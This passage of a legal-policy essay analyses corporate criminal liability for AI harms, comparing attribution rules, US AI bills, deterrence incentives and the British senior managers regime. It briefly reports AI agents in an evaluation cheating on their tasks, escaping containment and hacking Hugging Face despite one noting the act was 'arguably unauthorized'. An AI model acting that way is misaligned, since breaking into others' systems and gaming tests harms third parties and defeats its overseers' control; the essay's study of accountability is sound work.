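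The standard would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could show that it tried to isolate the agents, that its security team responded to the crash, and that it removed exposed credentials before resuming testing. A prosecutor would point to the sighting in late May, the alert on June 27, and the return to testing before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the company's monitoring inadequate.

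Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI writes that its own security alert on July 19 led it to discover the break-in and that it then notified Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Jurors would probably think better of a company whose monitoring eventually worked than of one that had to be told.

Hindsight would also be a problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. It now seems obvious that agents should have a safe way to give up on a task that may be impossible, but this may have been much less obvious in June.

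OpenAI told California that every major laboratory has had this problem, which would also be a natural defence at a criminal trial. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed or confirmed intrusions by their models. But common practice does not always excuse a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a civil case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand found the owner at fault for not having working radios, although few tug owners supplied them. He wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices. OpenAI would fare better under Diamantis's test for corporate knowledge, which compares a company with its peers.

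### Rival rules of attribution

Instead of creating a new offence, legislators could change the rules for deciding whose acts and whose faults belong to a company. The existing and proposed rules differ a good deal:

| Rule | Whose act counts | Where the court looks for fault |
|---|---|---|
| American respondeat superior | Any employee's, within the job and partly for the company's benefit | In that employee |
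| Diamantis's proposal | Also that of an AI system the company controls and benefits from | In the system's pattern of harmful conduct |
| British senior manager rule | A senior manager's, within the manager's authority | In that manager |
| Canadian negligence rule | Several representatives', taken together | In the responsible senior officers |
| Australian federal code | An employee's, agent's or officer's | In the board, senior managers or the corporate culture |
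| Slabe's offence | The AI system's | In the company's precautions |

Diamantis would in effect treat a company's AI as its employee. Slabe objects that this ignores the company's precautions, because respondeat superior treats an employee's acts as the company's own. The Portland hotel case supports him, because the manager's instructions did not protect the hotel company from liability. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could be guilty however well it had built the test environment.

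Slabe adds that inferring a state of mind from a pattern of harm would take a long and expensive investigation. The evidence may be easier to obtain than he suggests. During the attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", which would be damaging evidence against a human defendant. Such text may not show knowledge, though, and a criminal court would be poorly suited to deciding whether it does. Diamantis's rule also requires that the company benefit, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from agents that cheated on its own test.

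The British rule would not cover the break-in, because it requires a senior manager to personally commit the offence, and no manager at OpenAI hacked anyone. British courts used to convict a company of most serious crimes only if its "directing mind and will", usually a director, had committed them. In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes, and a government bill introduced in 2025 proposed extending it to all crimes.

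Canada adopted its rule on combining representatives' conduct after the Westray mine explosion of 1992, which killed 26 miners. A prosecutor could use it to combine the conduct of the team that saw the message board in May with that of the staff who let the evaluation continue in June. However, an AI agent is not a representative, and the rule applies only to existing offences of negligence, which do not include hacking.

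Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further. A court can find that a company authorised or permitted an offence because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it, or because the company failed to maintain a culture of compliance. Prosecutors have seldom used this provision, perhaps because culture is difficult to prove. The code's lesser-known rule on negligence suits AI companies better. A court may judge the conduct of any number of employees as a whole, and may treat a company's failure to provide adequate systems for getting relevant information to the people who need it as evidence of negligence. Both OpenAI in June and the company in the release example failed in this way. The rule still requires an offence of negligence and an act by an employee, agent or officer.

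The Australian law professor Elise Bant has proposed a theory called systems intentionality, which does not depend on finding a human actor. On this theory, a company reveals its intentions through the systems it designs and keeps using, including automated ones. Some judges of Australia's High Court drew on it in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case about a college that had removed two safeguards from its enrolment process. The college then enrolled many students who were unsuitable or did not understand that they were taking on debt.

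The theory fits a company that removes a safeguard knowing what the safeguard prevents. OpenAI's test was designed to contain agents, so a single escape is weak evidence of what the company intended. If OpenAI had kept running the same test unchanged after dozens of escapes, a court could more reasonably conclude that it accepted the escapes. Even then, accepting a risk is closer to recklessness than to intent, and the theory would need careful limits before anyone used it to convict.

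### Penalties in current AI laws

The two best-known American statutes on advanced AI contain no criminal penalties for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had allowed up to $10 million and $30 million.

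Neither statute clearly covers the Hugging Face incident. The state laws generally require reports of incidents that involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Slabe could use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model's conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. A legislature has therefore already compared an AI system's acts to crimes without attributing a state of mind to the system.

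An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to criminal liability because it originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Critics warned that people could go to prison for honest mistakes about their models, although perjury requires a wilful falsehood. Legislators removed the clause in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. The clause would have avoided the problem of divided knowledge by making one named person responsible for the certification, but it would have punished only wilfully false statements.

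US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that is closer to Slabe's offence. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Murphy said that executives could face prison.

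The knowledge requirement would hardly matter for the most advanced models, because their developers test them for hacking ability and publish the results. A trial would therefore depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, as under Slabe's proposal. As reported, the bill does not make the developer prove this, so prosecutors would presumably have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the voice-cloning company.

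A narrower pending bill would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others, according to PYMNTS. Another pending bill would require large developers to be able to shut their models down, with civil penalties of up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*).

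### The release example under the proposed offence

The voice-cloning company developed and released its model, so the second element of Slabe's offence is easy to prove. The first is more doubtful because he does not say how much harm the threshold would require. If Congress used the state laws' $1 billion figure, frauds against hundreds of people would fall far below it, and so would the damage to Hugging Face that prompted the proposal. A threshold of $100,000 in losses would probably cover the frauds, but it would also cover many crimes in which somebody used a chatbot.

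Causation is also a problem. The model produced the voices, but a human chose the victims and took their money. Slabe defines the act as conduct by an AI system that "caused" harm, while the defence he proposes refers to precautions against a system "materially assisting or encouraging" it. Elsewhere he writes that the state must prove that the system caused or materially contributed to the harm. A statute would have to use the wider wording in defining the offence to cover foreseeable misuse. With the narrower wording, the offence would cover little beyond agents that act on their own.

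If the wider wording applied, the company would have to defend its precautions, and it would probably fail. It tested the model, but A's finding never reached D. Nobody acted on the complaints B saw, even though the company had run a limited trial. C then loosened the filter, and nothing suggests anyone tested the model again. D's honest belief that the model had passed its tests would be no defence for the company, because the jury would be judging the procedure that produced the summary.

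Under an offence of failing to prevent harm, the prosecutor would not need to combine what the five employees knew or prove that any of them was guilty. The scattering of knowledge among employees, which protects the company under the ordinary rules, would be some of the best evidence that its precautions were poor.

The result could be different if D had received A's report and delayed the release until the model would clone a voice only after the voice's owner had recorded a consent statement. A fraudster might still have got round that check and cheated the same number of people. The company would then have a good defence, whereas it would be guilty under a strict liability offence.

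D and E would face no charge in either version, since the offence applies only to companies. A legislature could add a clause on responsible officers, but it would then have to decide whether D must prove that the company's precautions were reasonable. The argument that the defendant holds the evidence is much weaker for D, who saw only a summary and may have left the company before the trial.

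## Effects on safety work inside AI companies

Prosecutors seldom charge the officers of food and drug companies, and they would probably charge few people over decisions to deploy models. A criminal law on releasing models would therefore mainly affect ordinary work, such as whether A writes down an alarming result and whether anyone shows it to D.

### Deterring a company and deterring an officer

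Economists treat a penalty as a price. Its expected cost is its size multiplied by the probability of incurring it, and a rational actor obeys the law when that cost exceeds the gain from breaking it. Diamantis adds that legislators can raise the probability without paying for more investigators by changing what prosecutors must prove.

Suppose the company in the release example could test its voice model for another month, and that releasing it without those tests is a crime. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

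- Releasing the model now instead of in a month is worth $50 million in profit.
- Skipping the tests creates a 2% chance that a court will convict the company.
- The fine would be $100 million.

The expected fine is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million. The company gains $50 million by accepting that risk, so it releases the model. The company would decide differently only if the fine were more than $2.5 billion or prosecutors won more than half the time.

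Now suppose the law also threatens D with prison, and signing creates a 2% chance of a short sentence. D will receive a $100,000 bonus if the model comes out on time, but would pay $10 million to avoid the sentence, counting the lost career as well as the months in prison. The expected cost to D is $200,000, twice the bonus, so D asks for the extra month. D is easier to deter than the company because D would bear the whole sentence but receives only one five-hundredth of the profit.

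This result depends on the assumed numbers. If the chance of prison fell to 0.5%, the expected cost to D would be $50,000 and D would sign. The company could also pay D in advance for the risk by raising the bonus to $250,000, which would make signing worthwhile again and cost the company almost nothing compared with $50 million. Real officers don't calculate like this, though, and a case such as the DeCosters' may frighten them more than the odds justify.

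The threat of prison also doesn't make D weigh the benefits of delay against its cost. If the extra tests would save fraud victims $80 million, the delay is worth its cost. If they would save $5 million, it probably isn't, at least if a dollar of lost profit matters as much as a dollar of stolen savings. D delays in both cases, because neither figure affects D's bonus or sentence. Diamantis gives the example of drunk driving, which a country could reduce by banning cars, at an absurd cost. A negligence standard is better than strict liability here because D can avoid prison by insisting on reasonable tests, without having to refuse every risky release.

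### Three rules compared

The arithmetic above uses a fixed chance of conviction, but employees can change that chance by what they test, record and report. The table compares the likely effects of three rules, assuming that officer liability applies to a strict liability offence and aggregated knowledge applies to an offence that requires knowledge.

| Incentive | Officer liability | Aggregated knowledge | Reasonable-precautions defence |
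|---|---|---|---|
| To test | Strong where testing can prevent a violation | Mixed, because a test can prevent harm but can also give the company guilty knowledge | Strong, because the company has to show what it did |
| To write down results | Fairly strong, because prosecutors don't need to prove knowledge, though a record may lengthen a sentence | Weak, because a written result is easy to prove | Strong, because the company needs records for its defence |
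| To pass warnings upward | Strong for officers, who need to hear in time to act | Strong, because leaving a warning with a junior employee does not protect the company | Strong, because a lost warning suggests poor precautions |
| To delegate | Weak, because the officer remains responsible | Little effect | Little effect if the company supervises the work |
| To take a safety post | Weak if the post includes power over releases | Little effect, because only the company is liable | Fairly strong, because the post carries little personal risk and the company needs it done well |

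Aggregated knowledge has the least obvious effects. Diamantis argues that respondeat superior encourages companies to keep information scattered, because a company is safer when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. Adding up employees' knowledge reverses this incentive, because the company is responsible for all of it anyway and so has a strong reason to collect and use it. He worries that companies would then collect too much, and quotes a judge who thought that attributing everything every employee knows "would likely paralyze a corporation".

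His argument works well for information that employees pick up in the course of their jobs, such as B's complaints, but less well for information that comes from tests. Nobody at the company knows that the voice model makes convincing extortion calls until A tries it, and if the company never asks A to try, there is no such knowledge to aggregate. Aggregation therefore gives a company a reason to pass on what its staff have learned, but it may also give it a reason to test less.

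Officer liability could make safety jobs less useful. A head of safety who can block a release has the authority that *Park* requires for liability, while one who can only give advice is at much less risk. Cautious candidates would ask for advisory posts, and the company's lawyers might recommend such posts too. A legislature could reduce this problem by placing liability on whoever approves the release and giving a safety officer a defence if she objected in writing and was overruled.

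A precautions defence gives the best incentives of the three, but a company may hire staff and write policies mainly to show them to a jury. In 2019, Diamantis cited an estimate that JPMorgan had three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents, and quoted a warning that some expensive programmes are "hollow facades". An AI company has a limited number of people who can find dangerous behaviour in a model, and if A has to fill in forms, A has less time for testing.

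### When a warning becomes evidence

Suppose A is about to email D that the model can imitate a child begging for money. If D reads the email and signs anyway, D may be reckless, and so may the company under respondeat superior. If A mentions the problem in a corridor instead, D's knowledge will be much harder to prove. If A says nothing, D remains innocent. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding a conviction for a knowledge-based crime might prefer silence, though silence would make the fraud more likely.

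One reply is that wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so D would gain nothing by telling A not to put a suspected problem in writing. The doctrine gives people who already suspect a problem a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't cover managers who never suspected one because they never paid for the test. Proof of suspicion also usually comes from a message or a witness, so the doctrine may mostly catch people who are careless about what they write.

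A duty to test addresses the worry more directly, because the company can no longer lawfully stay ignorant. The duty also has to cover what happens to the results. Otherwise a company could run easy versions of the required tests and give D a one-line summary. If the law made it an offence to approve a release without the full results, D would have a bigger legal problem if A's email never arrived than if it contained alarming results.

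The other common reply is to reward companies that look for problems and report them. Diamantis notes that a company with an effective compliance programme can get a lighter sentence under federal sentencing guidelines, and that under Justice Department policy prosecutors should consider the programme when deciding whether to bring charges. But he cites the law professor Jennifer Arlen, who argued in 2012 that the sentence reduction is too small when a company's own policing makes the government much more likely to discover its misconduct.

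In the earlier example, the company without good records faced a 2% chance of a $100 million fine, an expected cost of $2 million. Suppose thorough records raise the chance of conviction to 10% and the court halves the fine as a reward for keeping them. The expected cost rises to $5 million, so the records leave the company worse off. To make them worthwhile, the court would have to cut the fine by more than 80%, or, with the fine halved, the tests would have to prevent enough misuse to bring the chance of conviction below 4%. Good testing might well achieve that, but the company's lawyers can predict the effect of an incriminating email more confidently than they can predict how many frauds a test will prevent.

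Companies might also send safety findings through their lawyers to try to keep them confidential. American law protects communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still ask A what the model did. But C, who controls the filter, might never see a finding marked as confidential legal advice.

Records can also help the people who make them. If D reads A's finding, asks for a stronger safeguard and writes down why the remaining risk seems acceptable, a jury may still disagree, but it will find it harder to infer recklessness. That protection depends on jurors judging the decision by what D knew at the time, which may be hard for them after hundreds of frauds.

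### Evidence from British banking

The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. The act also changed the rules for auditors and boards, so it is hard to tell how much certification achieved by itself. The effect of criminal enforcement is similarly hard to isolate in pollution and workplace safety law, because inspections and civil penalties usually operate alongside it.

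Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is a closer comparison for an AI company, because it requires a firm to decide in advance who is responsible for what. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", and the regime that followed began for banks in March 2016. Regulators must approve the most senior managers, each of whom has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to carry them out. A map shows how the responsibilities fit together across the firm. Breaking the regime's conduct rules is normally a regulatory matter rather than a crime.

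The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed its own regime in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA chose a balanced sample of 140 firms and also surveyed individual senior managers. About 95% of the firms said the regime was having a positive effect, and 94% of the managers who took part said they had seen positive changes in behaviour.

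Those figures are impressive but weak evidence, mainly because the managers were answering questions from their own supervisor about a regime meant to improve their behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered only 120 of about 1,500 institutions, but a sample of that size can be adequate. The PRA also left out firms such as asset managers and financial advisers, most of which joined the regime only in December 2019. Comparing them with banks before that date might have shown whether behaviour was improving outside the regime too.

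Other research has similar limits. For its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs the regime jointly with the PRA, interviewed 45 people at 15 banking firms, along with trade associations and others. It did not check what they said against documents. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, according to Mondaq. A more cautious AI company might test more thoroughly or avoid useful releases, and a survey of attitudes cannot distinguish between these effects.

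Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the senior managers and certification regime (SMCR). *Review of the senior managers & certification regime* (Ryder, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the FCA opened 71 investigations of senior managers between 2016 and 2022 and had closed 24 of them. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports separate official figures of 64 investigations and one penalty. A later fine against a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*.

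The best-known penalty came in 2018, when regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous complaint about his hiring. They allowed him to stay in his job. Ryder and colleagues call this insufficient, and a junior employee at Barclays might understandably have agreed. A rule meant to encourage warnings has to protect the people who give them, and a fine that a chief executive can easily afford does little to protect them.

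Ryder and colleagues conclude that the regime deters poorly because punishment is not likely, quick or severe. They show that fines on individuals fell from 28 in 2013/14 to none in 2022/23, but that decline began before the regime did, so it reflects the FCA's general approach more than the regime. They prefer the example of Britain's competition regulator, which secured 29 director disqualifications between December 2016 and May 2023. Disqualification is a promising penalty for AI executives too, because it removes a careless officer from the job without requiring the proof that should be needed for prison.

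A small number of penalties does not by itself show that the regime failed, because a regime that worked perfectly would also produce few. Firms' own reports of misconduct are ambiguous for the same reason. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, the PRA received 16 reports of senior managers breaking the conduct rules in about four and a half years, although it had approved some 7,850 senior posts. Either senior managers rarely broke the rules or firms were reluctant to report them. The PRA called the numbers modest and was not sure that this part of the regime was working as intended.

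If the surveys are right, managers changed their behaviour even though regulators hardly ever punished anyone. A plausible explanation is that people work differently when their duties are written down, because they know which questions they will have to answer if something goes wrong. Fear may have contributed at the start. The PRA reports that initial nervousness about the regime faded as people became familiar with it, which the deterrence model also predicts when penalties turn out to be rare.

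The review gives some support to the worry about recruitment. People had told the PRA that firms might put forward candidates who resembled existing executives because they would be easier to get approved, and that outsiders might find senior jobs less attractive. The PRA treated these as risks and did not measure whether they had happened. The equivalent in an AI company would be choosing a head of safety with a reassuring career in compliance over a candidate who knows how to find ways to make a model fail.

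Paperwork has become the main complaint about the Senior Managers regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed reducing this burden while keeping the regime's overall effect. By July 2026 a new bill was under discussion, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) was urging firms to make sure that regulators removed at least half of the administrative work, as planned.

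### The crime of causing a bank to fail

Britain also created a crime for the most serious cases. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* came into force on the same day as the senior managers regime. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

1. A senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank's business would run, or failed to take steps that could have prevented it.
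2. The manager was aware at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the bank to fail.
3. The manager's conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in that position.
4. The decision did cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison, as the barrister Doyle explains in *The Reckless Senior Banker*.

City AM's *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called the offence an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it took effect. Prosecutors have made little or no use of it since. Banks seldom fail, and when one does, a jury would have to separate the effect of one decision from the effects of a bad economy and years of other decisions. The offence also came too late to apply to the bankers whose conduct inspired it. HBOS, a large British bank, failed in 2008, and according to the FCA, regulators closed their remaining investigations of its former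 senior managers without taking action.

The offence, as drafted in *Conduct of persons working in financial services sector*, covers a manager who fails to prevent a decision, as *Park* does, but unlike *Park* it requires awareness of the risk. A manager who never receives a bad forecast is therefore safe from prosecution, which again gives companies a reason not to put warnings in writing. City AM advised managers to keep sound records of their decisions. This is good advice for managers who considered the risk carefully, but those who did not have less reason to follow it.

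An AI version might punish a senior manager for a reckless deployment decision that causes a catastrophe. D in the release example would not be liable, because D was unaware of the danger and no catastrophe occurred. The offence would also do little to encourage better testing before deployment, since managers who had read the results would be most at risk of conviction. Prosecutors could bring charges far more often under an offence of approving a release without the required tests, for which a lighter sentence would be enough.

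### Naming a responsible person in advance

In at least one case, a written statement of responsibilities meant that the PRA did not need to work out afterwards whose job it had been to manage a project. Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' records to a new computer system. The PRA fined him £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB properly supervised the outside supplier involved. According to Linklaters, the findings started from his statement, which covered the move and the bank's compliance with outsourcing rules. The statement also named him as the owner of a risk listed in TSB's risk register, that the move would harm customers.

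The company in the release example would have benefited from a similar statement before the launch, perhaps one that made D responsible for approving the release and another manager responsible for sending D every serious test result. If A's finding had still not reached D, investigators would have known whom to ask first. Naming one person for the whole release would have been less useful, because the failure was in passing information from one person to another.

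A company can also use a named person as a scapegoat. E set the release date, and D might have had little chance of changing it. If the statement made D alone responsible for safety, E could keep pushing for speed and then point to D's signature. D would face the threat of prison even though E was causing the hurry.

Three conditions would reduce this danger. The named officer should have a testing budget and the power to delay a release. The chief executive should remain responsible for the deadline and the choice of officer. An officer who objects in writing should be able to take the objection to the board, and should have a defence if the board overrules her. Without these conditions, a law would encourage companies to offer the job to someone ambitious, junior and easy to replace.

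Separating commercial and safety roles also matters. The former Wyelands chief executive had at various times performed some or all of the duties of chief executive, chief risk officer and finance chief. A&O Shearman treats this as unusual, but at a small AI company it might be normal for one founder to set the launch date, judge the test results and talk to investors. Naming that founder in advance as the responsible person makes it easy to decide whom to blame, but it does not give the company anyone who can block a launch.

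### What the companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump that would create some of this structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

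In December the companies, now including SpaceX in place of xAI, agreed to deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

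These dates do not guarantee much testing. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor might also have to wait a month for the internal standards it would use to judge the controls.

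The promised structure would still help warnings get through. An internal team at the voice-cloning company could have compared D's summary with A's results and noticed the difference, and B could have taken complaints to that team. But under the accord, reports go to a board committee that may meet only a few times a year, so D could sign a release between meetings. The companies have promised a team and a committee, which does not amount to naming the officer who must read the full results before each launch.

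Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, so a company that fails to hire an auditor commits no crime.

The accord's main legal effect may be to shape what counts as careful. If six leading companies all send serious test results to a board committee, a seventh will find it harder to argue that nobody does this. Prosecutors could use the same practice as evidence under Diamantis's test of what comparable companies would have known, or to rebut a company's claim that it took reasonable precautions. The risk is that the six will agree on undemanding standards, and each will then cite the other five as evidence that it was careful.

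Criminal liability could make the new auditors more or less useful, depending on the offence. If guilt required knowledge, a company's lawyers would have reason to limit what the auditor examined and to prefer vague reports, because a precise finding would make the board aware of the danger. If the offence were releasing a model without giving the auditor's full report to the person who approves the release, the company would gain nothing from hiding the report, though it might still look for a lenient auditor. Legislators would therefore need to set minimum tests and stop companies from dismissing auditors for finding too many problems.
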